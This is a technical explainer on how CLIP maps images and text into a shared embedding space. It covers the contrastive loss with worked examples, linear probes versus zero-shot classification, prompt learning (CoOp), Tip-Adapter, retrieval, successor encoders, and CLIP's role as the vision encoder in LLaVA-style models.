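# CLIP as a feature extractor, and what interpreting it shows about how it links images and text

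## How CLIP places images and text in one space

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. One network turns an image into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the other turns text into a vector of the same length. These vectors are called embeddings, and the space they share, where images can be compared with text, is called the joint space. Training pulls the embeddings of an image and a text together when the text is the image's caption and pushes them apart when it is not. After training, a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" have embeddings that point in similar directions.

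OpenAI presented CLIP as an image classifier that needs no labelled training images, but it is now more often used as a component of other systems. Systems that answer questions about pictures, locate objects or generate images from descriptions use vectors from one of CLIP's two networks, or from a later network trained in a similar way. Because of this reuse, researchers now study what the vectors contain. An image's vector has to hold whatever in the image helps to pick out its caption, but the training does not determine how the vector represents that information, or whether the image and text networks represent a concept such as "red" or "baseball" in the same way.

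### The data and the task

Image classifiers before CLIP mostly learned a fixed list of categories from hand-labelled photographs. More than 25,000 workers annotated ImageNet, the best-known collection of this kind. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) instead used text that already accompanies images on the internet. They collected 400 million image-text pairs by searching for text that contained one of 500,000 queries. They started the query list with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, then added frequent word pairs, titles of frequently searched articles and entries from the lexical database WordNet. They took at most 20,000 pairs per query, which kept the most common subjects from dominating the dataset. OpenAI has not released the dataset.

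OpenAI first trained a network to predict each caption word by word. It learned slowly because the text that accompanies images varies widely and its exact wording is hard to predict. It took three times as long to learn to recognise ImageNet's categories as a simpler model that predicted only which words occur in the caption, regardless of order. Replacing the simpler model's word prediction with a matching task made learning another four times more efficient. In this task, the networks receive a batch of images and captions and must identify which caption belongs to which image. CLIP was trained on batches of 32,768 pairs.

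### From pixels to an embedding

Radford and colleagues trained eight versions of CLIP. Three of them use a vision transformer as the image encoder, the network that turns an image into an embedding. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) had introduced this design a few months earlier. It applied the transformer, until then used mainly for language, to pieces of an image. The example here is the largest version, ViT-L/14 ("L" for large, 14 for the size of the pieces).

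The encoder first cuts the image into square patches. An image of height $H$ and width $W$ gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches of side $P$, so a 224-by-224-pixel image with 14-pixel patches gives 256. Each patch has 14 × 14 pixels with three colour values each, or 588 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into a vector of 1,024 numbers called a patch token. The encoder adds a learned position embedding to each patch token to record where the patch was in the image. It also puts an extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The class token starts out the same for every image and is used to collect information about the image as a whole. CLIP then normalises the 257 tokens, a small addition to the original design.

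The tokens then pass through 24 layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, moves information between tokens using 16 heads that run in parallel. For each token, a head computes 257 weights, one for every token, that add up to one. It then uses these weights to sum linearly transformed copies of the tokens. A head might, for instance, give the class token mostly information from the patches that show a face. The second part is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a small two-layer network that processes each token separately.

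Neither part overwrites the tokens. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write the two steps of layer $l$ as

$$\hat{Z}^{l} = \mathrm{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1}) + Z^{l-1}, \qquad Z^{l} = \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat{Z}^{l}) + \hat{Z}^{l},$$

where $Z$ holds all the tokens, MSA stands for attention with several heads, and the equations leave out normalisation for simplicity. The running sum is known as the residual stream. Its practical importance for interpretation is considerable: the class token that leaves the last layer equals its starting value plus 24 attention updates plus 24 MLP updates. One can therefore ask how much each layer, or each head within a layer, contributed directly to the result.

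At the end, the image encoder discards the patch tokens and keeps the class token. A learned matrix $P$ (not the patch size) projects this token from 1,024 dimensions to the 768 of the joint space. CLIP then divides the resulting vector by its length, so that it has length one. The text embedding also has length one, so the dot product of the image and text embeddings is their cosine similarity. It is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

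The other five versions of CLIP use a ResNet, a convolutional network that slides small learned filters across the image to build a grid of features instead of exchanging information between patches. ResNets usually end by averaging over the grid, but Radford and colleagues replaced the average with a single attention layer that weights the locations. They found the ResNets about three times less compute-efficient than the vision transformers, which is one reason most later work uses vision transformers. However, important studies of individual neurons in CLIP examined a ResNet.

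The text encoder is also a transformer. It splits lower-cased text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of about 49,000, and accepts at most 76 tokens. In its base size it has 12 layers with 8 heads each. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the end-of-text marker can gather information from the whole text. The encoder normalises the final activation at that marker and projects it into the joint space. The comparison therefore uses the activation from only one position in each encoder.

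### The contrastive loss

A loss is the number that training tries to make small. Let $x_i$ be the embedding of image $i$ and $y_i$ that of its caption, in a batch of $N$ pairs. CLIP's loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}} + \log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right).$$

The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for image $i$, out of all captions in the batch. The second is the probability it assigns to the right image for caption $i$, out of all images in the batch. The loss is symmetric because it averages the two directions. The factor $t$ multiplies every similarity before the exponential, so a larger $t$ makes small differences in similarity matter more. It is the inverse of the temperature, which started at 0.07 (so $t$ was about 14.3) and was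 adjusted during training. Radford and colleagues capped $t$ at 100 because larger values made training unstable.

A batch of three pairs, with invented similarities, makes the arithmetic visible:

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a red car" | "a bowl of soup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the dog | **0.26** | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Photo of the car | 0.22 | **0.27** | 0.23 |
| Photo of the soup | 0.20 | 0.22 | **0.25** |

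With $t = 100$, the dog's row becomes 26, 24 and 21. The fraction depends only on the differences between these numbers, so the right caption gets probability $1/(1 + e^{-2} + e^{-5})$, about 0.88. The car's caption gets 0.98 and the soup's 0.95. Down the columns, the right images get 0.98, 0.95 and 0.87. The loss, which averages the negative logarithms of these six probabilities, is 0.072. Guessing evenly among the three would give 1.10, so the loss is low even though no similarity in the table exceeds 0.27.

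Adding 0.6 to all nine entries raises the matching pairs to between 0.85 and 0.87 but leaves the loss at exactly 0.072, because the differences between entries stay the same. An image can also have a high similarity with its own caption and still have a high loss, if a wrong caption's similarity is higher. If the dog photo had similarity 0.90 with its own caption, 0.92 with the car's and 0.85 with the soup's, its own caption would get a probability of only 0.12, and that row alone would contribute a loss of 2.1 to the average.

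Even when the right caption ranks first, its probability depends on its margin over the wrong captions, the value of $t$, and the number of wrong captions. At the initial value of $t$, the dog's caption in the table would still rank first, but its probability would be 0.45 instead of 0.88. A full-sized batch has 32,767 wrong captions. If they were all equally far below the right one and $t$ were at its cap, a margin of 0.10 in cosine similarity would give the right caption a probability of about 40 percent, and a margin of 0.15 would give it 99 percent. In this calculation, the right caption doesn't need a similarity near one to get a high probability.

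The loss also treats every other caption in the batch as wrong, even when one fits the image. For example, a batch may well contain two photographs of dogs, each with a caption that fits both. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, call the assumption "noisy and imperfect". Their alternative, SigLIP, classifies each image-text pair separately as a match or a mismatch, so captions no longer compete. The model's probability of a match is $1/(1+e^{-(t\,x_i\cdot y_j + b)})$, with a learned bias $b$. Since almost all pairs in a batch are mismatches, $b$ starts at −10, so that the model initially predicts a mismatch by default. Under this loss the absolute level of similarity does matter, although the model can shift the level needed for a match by changing $b$.

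### Reading features from a trained encoder

A feature extractor is a trained network whose outputs or internal activations serve as the input to another model or task. It is called a frozen encoder when its weights stay fixed while another model trains on top of it. Freezing preserves what the encoder has learned and saves compute, since one can compute the vectors for a collection of images once and store them.

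The simplest model to train on CLIP's features is a linear probe. For a feature vector $f$, it computes one score per class, $Wf + b$, and picks the class with the highest score. With 768 features and ten classes, it has 7,690 parameters, compared with about 300 million in the image encoder. Retraining the encoder for each task usually gives higher accuracy, but it can also hide gaps in what the encoder originally learned by repairing them. Radford and colleagues preferred probes because they are too limited to make such repairs, so the gaps show up in the results. A successful probe shows that a weighted sum of the features can recover a property, but not whether CLIP itself uses that property.

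Features can come from several places in the model. The final embedding is a single vector for the whole image, and the only one that the loss compares with text. Tasks that depend on location need the patch tokens, of which ViT-L/14 has 256. In the class-token version of CLIP, the last layer's patch outputs never enter the loss, because only the class token goes on to the projection. Patches affect training through earlier layers, from which the class token gets its information. A patch that shows a dog therefore may not match the word "dog", and *CLIP Tricks You* (2026) found that tokens from the region a text describes tend to have low similarity to that text.

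Intermediate layers are a third source of features, and sometimes a better one than the output. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) connected a language model to different layers of a 50-layer encoder with CLIP-style training. On questions about documents and charts, the average score was 65.9 with features from layer 47 and 56.6 with features from the last layer. They attribute the difference to the final layers specialising in producing the single vector used in the loss and losing more widely useful features. The text encoder also holds a vector for every token of the prompt, in addition to the final text embedding, and an image generator can use the whole sequence.

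### Successors

Several research groups have since changed parts of this design. OpenCLIP kept the architecture but used open code and two billion public image-text pairs from the LAION collection, as Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues describe in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022). Their ViT-L/14 came within 0.3 points of OpenAI's on ImageNet (75.2 against 75.5 percent) but did ten points better at finding the image that fits a caption, a difference they attribute to the training data. SigLIP changed the loss, as described above, and combines its patch tokens into an embedding with an attention layer instead of a class token. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) adds more training tasks. A decoder used only during training learns to write captions and locate the regions they mention, and late in training the encoder also learns to predict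 the features of the full image from a crop and those of hidden patches from visible ones. These tasks are meant to improve the patch tokens. The training data cover 109 languages, though 90 percent comes from English pages. Meta FAIR's *Meta CLIP 2* (2025) mainly changes how the data are selected, balancing common and rare concepts separately in each of 329 languages. Adding other languages had tended to lower accuracy in English, but here the larger ViT-H/14 model rose from 80.5 to 81.3 percent on ImageNet, while the smaller ViT-L/14 still lost a little. Perception Encoder, also from Meta, keeps the contrastive loss but increases image resolution in stages, uses stronger image augmentation, and trains on 5.4 billion pairs, with a final round on 22 million captioned videos. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) still includes OpenAI's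 2021 ViT-L/14 in its comparison, alongside SigLIP 2 and Meta CLIP 2.

### Why interpret a joint space

Researchers who find a meaningful direction inside an ordinary image network have to guess its meaning from the images that score highest on it. In CLIP, they can also compare a direction in the joint space with text, since the dot product between the direction and a phrase's embedding measures how well the phrase fits. Gandelsman and colleagues use this to label attention heads in the image encoder, because each head's direct contribution, once projected, lies in the same space as the text embeddings. The method can only assign labels from a supplied list of phrases, and it assumes that a word and the corresponding visual feature point in roughly the same direction, which needs checking.

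Interpreting CLIP also has a practical use, because it can help to establish where an encoder's faults arise and whether users can work around them. If a frozen encoder gives two images nearly the same features, few models trained on those features will reliably tell the images apart, and every product that shares the encoder will have the same fault. OpenAI's January 2021 announcement, *CLIP*, reported that the model did only slightly better than chance at counting objects and judging the distance to the nearest car. The model was tested by matching images with text, but the text side and the wording can't fully explain the poor result on counting, because Radford and colleagues also found low accuracy when they trained a linear probe on the image features.

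The joint space also makes it possible to test whether a concept is shared between images and text. Given many captioned images, one can look for a direction that separates images with a dog from those without, then check whether the same direction separates captions that mention a dog from those that don't. This test isn't possible with a network that handles only images. A direction found in the images may not separate the captions, because CLIP's loss constrains only the differences between similarities, and image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the joint space.

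## Classification with frozen CLIP embeddings

CLIP is trained to pick the right caption for an image out of a batch of captions. Replacing the captions with class names lets it classify images the same way. This is called zero-shot classification, and it needs no labelled training images. The alternative is to train a linear probe on labelled images, without using the text encoder. Both methods use the same frozen image encoder, yet their accuracy can differ by tens of points. A large gap suggests that the image features hold information that is not captured by comparing them with the class names.

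### From class names to a classifier

To build a zero-shot classifier, one puts each class name into a template such as "a photo of a beagle", runs the sentence through the text encoder and keeps the embedding. Let $w_k$ be the embedding for class $k$ and $x$ the embedding of an image. The probability of class $k$ is

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{t\,w_k\cdot x}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,w_j\cdot x}},$$

where the sum runs over all classes and $t$ is the same factor as in the training loss. With the text embeddings as the rows of a matrix $W$, the dot products for all classes are $Wx$. This is a linear classifier, like the probe $Wf + b$, except that it has no $b$ and its weights come from the text encoder. The text encoder runs only once per class, however many images follow.

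The template matters for two reasons that Radford and colleagues give. Captions on the internet are rarely a single word, and a bare name can be ambiguous. In a dataset of pet breeds, "boxer" is a dog, but on its own the word could equally mean an athlete. Suppose that embeddings had only three numbers, the first tracking dogs, the second cats and the third muscular bodies, and that a photo of a boxer dog had the embedding (0.8, 0, 0.6):

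| Text | Invented embedding | Dot product with the photo |
|---|---|---|
| "beagle" | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 |
| "Persian" | (0.28, 0.96, 0) | 0.22 |
| "boxer" | (0, 0, 1) | 0.60 |
| "a photo of a boxer, a type of pet" | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.96 |

With the three bare names, the classifier predicts "beagle". Replacing only the bare "boxer" with the longer prompt changes the prediction to "boxer".

Averaging the embeddings of several prompts can improve the match further. Suppose "a photo of a big boxer, a type of pet" has the embedding (0.96, 0, 0.28), whose dot product with the photo's embedding is 0.94. The average of the two boxer prompts, rescaled to length one, is about (0.82, 0, 0.57), and its dot product with the photo's embedding is above 0.99. The average is closer to the photo than either prompt because here the two prompts lie on opposite sides of it. On ImageNet, the template "a photo of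 a" raised CLIP's accuracy by 1.3 points over bare names, and averaging 80 prompts added another 3.5. Averaging adds no computation at classification time, because only the averaged embedding has to be stored.

In 2021 the best CLIP model reached 76.2 percent zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. This matched the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs. The earlier zero-shot result that Radford and colleagues used for comparison was 11.5 percent. They acknowledge that they repeatedly checked CLIP against full validation sets during development, which a user with no labelled images could not do.

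The classifier always assigns a label from the list it is given, so the choice of classes affects the result. In one test, Radford and colleagues classified photographs of faces using a list of demographic groups, animals and crime-related labels such as "thief". Of the children aged three to nine, 35.0 percent received a crime-related or animal label. When the list also contained "child", the figure fell to 4.3 percent. In another test, on surveillance footage, CLIP chose the right description of the scene 91.8 percent of the time. Accuracy dropped to 51.1 percent when the list also included a similar but wrong description, such as a car park with a red car instead of a white one.

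### What a linear probe recovers

Radford and colleagues compared CLIP's image features with those of other networks by training linear probes on 65 vision models across 27 datasets, including satellite photographs, car models, medical images and memes. They fitted a logistic regression for each pair of model and dataset, tuning only the strength of a penalty on large weights. They took the class token from CLIP's vision transformers before its projection into the joint space, so the probe could also use information that the projection discards.

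The best CLIP model scored five points higher on average than the best earlier system. It beat the strongest network trained on ImageNet, a Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, on 21 of the 27 datasets. The largest gains came on tasks where training on ImageNet's labels helps little: judging the sentiment of a sentence shown as an image (23.6 points), naming the country where a photo was taken (22.7) and identifying car models (15.9). EfficientNet was three points better on ImageNet itself. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that their collection of datasets is somewhat haphazard and was developed alongside CLIP, so the average may overstate how good the model is.

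The same datasets allow a comparison between the probe and the zero-shot classifier. These are the 2021 scores of the best CLIP model, in percent:

| Task | Guessing | Zero-shot | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds (Oxford-IIIT Pets) | 3 | 93.5 | 95.1 |
| Everyday objects (ImageNet) | 0.1 | 76.2 | 85.4 |
| Land use from satellite images (EuroSAT) | 10 | 59.6 | 98.1 |
| Number of objects in a scene (CLEVR) | 12.5 | 24.8 | 60.3 |
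| Distance to the nearest car (KITTI) | 25 | 21.9 | 69.2 |

On most datasets the zero-shot classifier scored 10 to 25 points lower than the probe. Zero-shot scores can be poor even when the image features are good, as with the satellite images. Their features separate the ten types of land almost perfectly, but the embeddings of phrases such as "annual crop land" do not point in the directions that separate them. Part of the probe's advantage is that its training images also show how the dataset distinguishes similar classes, such as annual and permanent crops.

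Counting was still hard for the probe, although the probe more than doubled the zero-shot score. The best of the other networks did not do much better, at 62.7 percent, which suggests that the difficulty was not specific to training on captions. For the distance to the nearest car, the features clearly held some information that the text prompts did not extract.

Zero-shot CLIP was also weak at recognizing handwritten digits. It classified 88 percent of them correctly, compared with 92.5 percent for logistic regression on the raw pixels. Radford and colleagues searched the training data and found almost no images that resembled these digits.

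### When a few labels do worse than a prompt

A probe usually beats the text prompt when trained on thousands of labels, but often loses to it when trained on only a few. Across the 20 datasets with at least 16 training images per class, Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP matched the average accuracy of a probe trained on CLIP's features with four labelled images per class. On flowers and satellite images, the probe needed only one image per class to beat the prompt, but it needed 16 on ImageNet and an estimated 184 on a dataset of facial expressions.

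A probe trained on a few images per class has to infer the concept that a prompt would name directly. One photograph of a beagle may also show grass, a collar and afternoon light, and with so few images, many different weightings of the features fit the labels equally well. The number of weights makes this worse, since a probe with 1,024 features and ImageNet's 1,000 classes has about a million weights to set, and four images per class provide only 4,000 examples. The probe starts with no information about what the classes are called, so it has to learn from these examples what the text encoder already provides.

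People did not show the same drop. Five volunteers sorted photographs of pets into 37 breeds with 54 percent accuracy, which rose to 76 percent after they saw one example of each breed. Almost all of the gain came from images they had been unsure about. Radford and colleagues tried to give the probe similar prior knowledge by penalising its weights for differing from those of the zero-shot classifier, but tuning often made the penalty so strong that the result was just the zero-shot classifier. Later methods combined the probe and the zero-shot classifier more effectively.

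### Learning the prompt: CoOp

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, introduce Context Optimization (CoOp), which replaces the words of the template with learned vectors. CoOp starts with $M$ random vectors $v_1, \dots, v_M$, each the size of one of CLIP's word embeddings. The prompt for class $k$ consists of these vectors followed by the ordinary word embedding of the class name. The frozen text encoder turns this sequence into $w_k$, and the formula for zero-shot classification gives the class probabilities for a labelled image. Training backpropagates the error through the text encoder but updates only $v_1, \dots, v_M$. After training, the text encoder produces one final $w_k$ per class, and classification proceeds as before.

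CoOp learns 16 vectors of 512 numbers each, or 8,192 values in total, which all classes share. That is less than a hundredth of the number a probe on ImageNet learns, and the class names still contribute to the classification. In tests on 11 datasets with a ResNet-50 image encoder, two examples per class were enough on average to beat hand-written prompts, and 16 examples raised accuracy by about 15 points. The gain was more than 45 points on satellite images but only 4.8 on ImageNet. The ImageNet gain is partly due to the weak baseline of a single hand-written prompt, and it falls to 2.5 points against an average of many prompts. Retraining the whole image encoder on the same 16 examples per class reduced ImageNet accuracy to 18 percent.

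The learned vectors are hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues looked up the nearest word in CLIP's vocabulary for each one. For pets they found "fluffy" and "paw", but also fragments with no obvious connection, and the sequence as a whole made no sense.

A more practical drawback is that the learned vectors adapt to the classes seen in training. *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) showed that a learned prompt works poorly for other classes in the same dataset. This weakens the main advantage of a text-based classifier, which is that one can add a class by typing its name. The paper proposes a small network that computes an extra prompt vector from each image. Another variant, KgCoOp, keeps the learned prompts close to hand-written ones. *MSGCoOp* (2025) still describes poor performance on new classes as the weak point of the original method.

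### Storing the examples: Tip-Adapter

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tip-Adapter*, keep the hand-written prompts and add a memory of labelled images. They pass each labelled image through the frozen image encoder and store its embedding $f_i$ together with its label $y_i$. A new image $x$ then receives the score

$$s_k = w_k\cdot x + \alpha \sum_{i:\,y_i = k} e^{-\beta(1 - f_i\cdot x)}$$

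for class $k$. The first term is the zero-shot score. The second adds a contribution from every stored image of class $k$, and this contribution is larger the more the stored image resembles the new one. With $\beta = 3$, a stored image with similarity 0.9 contributes 0.74 and one with similarity 0.5 contributes 0.22. A larger $\beta$ concentrates the score on the closest matches, and $\alpha$ sets how much the stored images count relative to the text. Zhang and colleagues recommend a larger $\alpha$ for images that differ a lot from CLIP's training data.

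This version involves no training at all, though someone still has to choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A second version, Tip-Adapter-F, treats the stored embeddings as a starting point and adjusts them by training, while both encoders and the labels stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues report these results on ImageNet with 16 examples per class:

| Method | Training time | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|
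| Zero-shot CLIP | none | 60.3 |
| Linear probe | 13 minutes | 56.1 |
| CoOp | 14 hours 40 minutes | 63.0 |
| Tip-Adapter | none | 62.0 |
| Tip-Adapter-F | 5 minutes | 65.5 |

With four examples per class, the probe fell to 41.2 percent, and CoOp, at 60.0, was still slightly below the zero-shot classifier. Tip-Adapter-F reached 62.5. It starts from the zero-shot classifier's scores and trains about 16 million parameters on ImageNet, far more than the probe, so a method doesn't need a small number of parameters to learn from few examples.

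The method remains in use. *Vision-Language Model-Based Phase-OTDR Event Classification* (2026) applies both versions to signals from a fibre-optic sensing system.

The probe comes last in the table because it starts from scratch and never uses the class names, not because linear classifiers are unsuited to small training sets. CoOp also ends up with a linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings. Even without the class names, the probe was about level with CoOp on textures, satellite images, flowers and aircraft in Zhou and colleagues' tests. *CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia* (2024) cites a conference paper from the same year that presents a "strong linear probe" for CLIP with few examples. Comparisons with the plain 2021 probe therefore probably overstate what the more elaborate methods add.

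### Images unlike the training set

An image classifier often loses accuracy on images from a new source, a problem called distribution shift. Zero-shot CLIP attracted attention in 2021 largely because it lost much less accuracy than other classifiers. Radford and colleagues compared it with a ResNet-101 that had the same accuracy on ImageNet, 76.2 percent. On ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of object in paintings, cartoons and sculptures, CLIP scored 88.9 percent and the ResNet 37.7. On sketches, CLIP scored 60.2 percent and the ResNet 25.2. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because ImageNet classifiers mislabel them, CLIP scored 77.1 percent and the ResNet 2.7.

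Most of this advantage disappeared when Radford and colleagues trained a probe on CLIP's features with all of ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, but the average over seven shifted datasets fell slightly, with losses of 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 2.8 on sketches. The only clear gain was on ImageNetV2, whose creators had followed ImageNet's collection procedure. One possible explanation, though they were not certain of it, is that the probe learns regularities that hold only in ImageNet, such as typical backgrounds, which a classifier built from text prompts cannot learn. CLIP's training data also contain many drawings and artworks, so these images were less of a shift for CLIP than for a network trained only on ImageNet's photographs. Zero-shot CLIP did badly on the handwritten digits, which were a real shift from its training data.

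Learned prompts largely avoid the probe's loss of accuracy on shifted images. Using a ViT-B/16 encoder and 16 ImageNet training examples per class, Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy on sketches at 34.8 percent for the probe, 46.2 percent for a hand-written prompt and 47.9 percent for CoOp, which learns its prompt, with four vectors. CoOp did slightly worse on shifted images with 16 vectors than with four, probably because the longer prompt fits the training images more closely.

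Probes on recent encoders still lose accuracy on new datasets. Lorenz, George and Marcel (2026), in *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, trained probes on 24 frozen encoders to distinguish real faces from printed photographs and replayed videos. When the training and test data came from the same dataset, InternViT-6B was the most accurate encoder, with an average error of 1.6 percent. When Lorenz and colleagues trained its probe on one dataset and tested it on the three others, the error rose from 4.4 percent to between 14.7 and 45.3 percent. A plausible reason is that the probe relies on traces of a particular camera or screen. The small CLIP ViT-B/32 offered the best balance between accuracy on new datasets and the amount of computation required.

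### Retrieval

Image search with CLIP is the same operation with different candidates. One compares a sentence's embedding with the stored embeddings of all images in a collection and returns the closest image, or ranks captions instead to find one for a given picture. Each image search requires only one new text embedding and a set of dot products.

The usual measure of matching between images and captions is how often the correct item ranks first. In 2021, without training on either collection, CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 88.0 percent of the images in Flickr30k and 58.4 percent of those in the larger MSCOCO. For finding the image that matches a caption, the figures were 68.7 and 37.8 percent. Having more candidates creates more chances for a wrong one to score slightly higher than the correct one. The same is true in classification, where CLIP correctly named the celebrity in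 a photograph 59.2 percent of the time when choosing from 100 names, but 43.3 percent of the time when choosing from 1,000.

One can also use an image to search for others, but CLIP's embeddings are better for finding the same kind of object than for finding a particular one. When Radford and colleagues used them to look for duplicates in their data, different footballs, or different flowers of the same species, had nearly identical embeddings. This fits the training task, since a caption seldom depends on which football is in the picture. But copies of the same finely textured image, resized with different software, sometimes had surprisingly low similarity.

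### Newer encoders

In 2021 CLIP's probes were well ahead of self-supervised networks, which learn from images without captions or labels. That lead has mostly gone. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a self-supervised encoder with seven billion parameters and compares it with SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, two of the successors that train on image-text pairs. These are accuracies of linear probes on the frozen encoders, in percent:

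| Test | DINOv3 | SigLIP 2 | Perception Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 88.4 | 89.1 | 89.3 |
| ImageNet-R (artwork) | 91.1 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 86.9 | 84.6 | 89.0 |
| iNaturalist 2021 (plant and animal species) | 89.8 | 82.7 | 87.0 |

The first three rows use a probe trained on ImageNet. The models' scores differ little on ImageNet itself and are almost identical with cleaner labels for the same images (90.4, 90.5 and 90.4). DINOv3 is several times larger than the other two models, so the table does not show which kind of training is more efficient. Probe scores are also poor predictors of how useful an encoder will be to a language model.

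The difference is much larger when the task is to find another photograph of the same landmark, artwork or street, without a probe. On the hard version of a test with Oxford landmarks, DINOv3 scored 60.7, Perception Encoder 32.7 and SigLIP 2 25.1. Training on captions evidently still favours recognising the kind of object over recognising the individual object. DINOv3's image training does not provide a matching text encoder, which is needed to build a classifier from class names.

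A larger text encoder does not always improve zero-shot classification. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) trained all 30 pairings of five image encoder sizes and six text encoder sizes from scratch on each of two datasets, with about 3 and 12 million captioned images. For most image encoders, average zero-shot accuracy rose with the size of the text encoder up to a point and then fell. On the larger dataset, an image encoder of 86 million parameters did best with a text encoder of 37 million, reaching 38.2 percent, compared with about 37 percent with a text encoder of 145 million. Linear-probe accuracy, by contrast, rose or levelled off as the text encoder grew.

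The cause appears to be overfitting. Larger text encoders lowered the loss on the training data, but beyond the best size they raised it on new image-text pairs. Char and colleagues then doubled the weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, for the text encoder alone. This raised the 145-million pairing's accuracy to 39.3 percent, above the best result with a smaller text encoder. Doubling it for the image encoder alone slightly lowered accuracy.

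The original CLIP was trained on over 30 times as many image-text pairs as the larger dataset here, and Char and colleagues note that the effect could shrink or disappear with more data. The largest image encoder already showed no decline on the 12 million pairs. The reduction in model size is still considerable for anyone training a CLIP-type model on a small collection, as one encoder pair matched the zero-shot accuracy of the standard ViT-B/16 design with 55 percent fewer parameters.

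## CLIP as the vision encoder of multimodal language models

A classifier built from CLIP can only choose among supplied labels. To answer an open question about a picture, such as what is written on a shop sign, a system also has to generate text. Multimodal language models do this by passing image features and the question to a language model. The features usually come from CLIP's image encoder or one of its successors. CLIP's text encoder is not used, because the language model processes the text.

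### The LLaVA design

LLaVA, released in 2023, joins a trained image encoder to a trained language model, and many later systems and experiments follow its design. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (Kim, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes its parts. The image encoder in LLaVA-1.5 is OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, run on images of 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder divides each image into 14-pixel-square patches, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 patch tokens of 1,024 numbers each. LLaVA takes these tokens from the 23rd of the encoder's 24 layers and leaves out the class token.

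A small network called a projector then converts each patch token $p_i$ into a vector $v_i$ of the size that the language model uses for words:

$$v_i = W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 p_i + b_1) + b_2.$$

The GELU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The projector has about 21 million weights if the language model's word vectors have 4,096 numbers, a common size for models with seven billion parameters. It converts each patch separately, so any comparison between patches has to happen in the encoder or the language model.

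The language model receives the system prompt, the 576 visual tokens and the user's question as a single sequence. It generates the answer one token at a time, and each text token can attend to all the visual tokens before it. An image takes up as much of the sequence as several hundred words. The number of visual tokens grows with the square of the resolution, from 256 at 224 pixels to 1,024 at 448, so capturing fine detail takes a lot of computation.

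Training has two stages. The first updates only the projector, using image-caption pairs (558,000 in LLaVA-1.5). The language model predicts each caption, and its errors pass back through its frozen weights to the projector. The second stage updates the projector and the language model together, using questions and instructions with answers (665,000 examples in LLaVA-1.5). CLIP's weights stay fixed throughout. Some later systems change this schedule. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla, 2026) skips the first stage, following earlier work that found a single stage more efficient.

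CLIP's final embedding would be a poor substitute for the patch tokens. It has 768 numbers for the whole image, while the 576 tokens have about 590,000. It is trained to match the image to the right caption, so it can lose details that captions rarely mention, such as a house number. Its main advantage is that it can be compared directly with CLIP's text embeddings, but this is of little use to a language model that has its own word vectors and needs a trained projector with either input.

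Even after projection, the visual tokens do not resemble words. Kim and colleagues trained a LLaVA model with the open language model Qwen2.5 (three billion parameters) and looked up the word vectors closest to each visual token. At the language model's input, the closest entries were mostly unrelated strings such as "_status", with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. At its output, the closest entries for the same positions were often fitting words, such as "tail" and "belly" for parts of a cat, although training never rewarded the model for producing words there. The language model evidently computes much of the relation between the image and words.

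### Choosing a layer

LLaVA's use of the second-to-last layer began as a rule of thumb. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs*, tested it by training a separate system on each of the 24 layers of ViT-L/14, with a language model of 1.4 billion parameters. These are some of their scores, in percent:

| Layer | Text in photographs (TextVQA) | Counts, positions and depth (CVBench) | Everyday scenes (RealWorldQA) | Whether an object is present (POPE) |
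|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.1 | 42.7 | 36.1 | 72.3 |
| 12 | 16.6 | 41.8 | 38.6 | 80.6 |
| 18 | 31.4 | 47.3 | 39.5 | 84.3 |
| 23 | 33.7 | 44.3 | 45.4 | 84.0 |
| 24 | 30.6 | 46.7 | 43.9 | 83.7 |

Layers 1 to 11 were almost useless for questions about written text. More training data, including text-reading examples, did not help layer 3, which still scored 8.0 percent. The early layers contain plenty of visual detail, but a small projector apparently cannot convert it into a form the language model can use.

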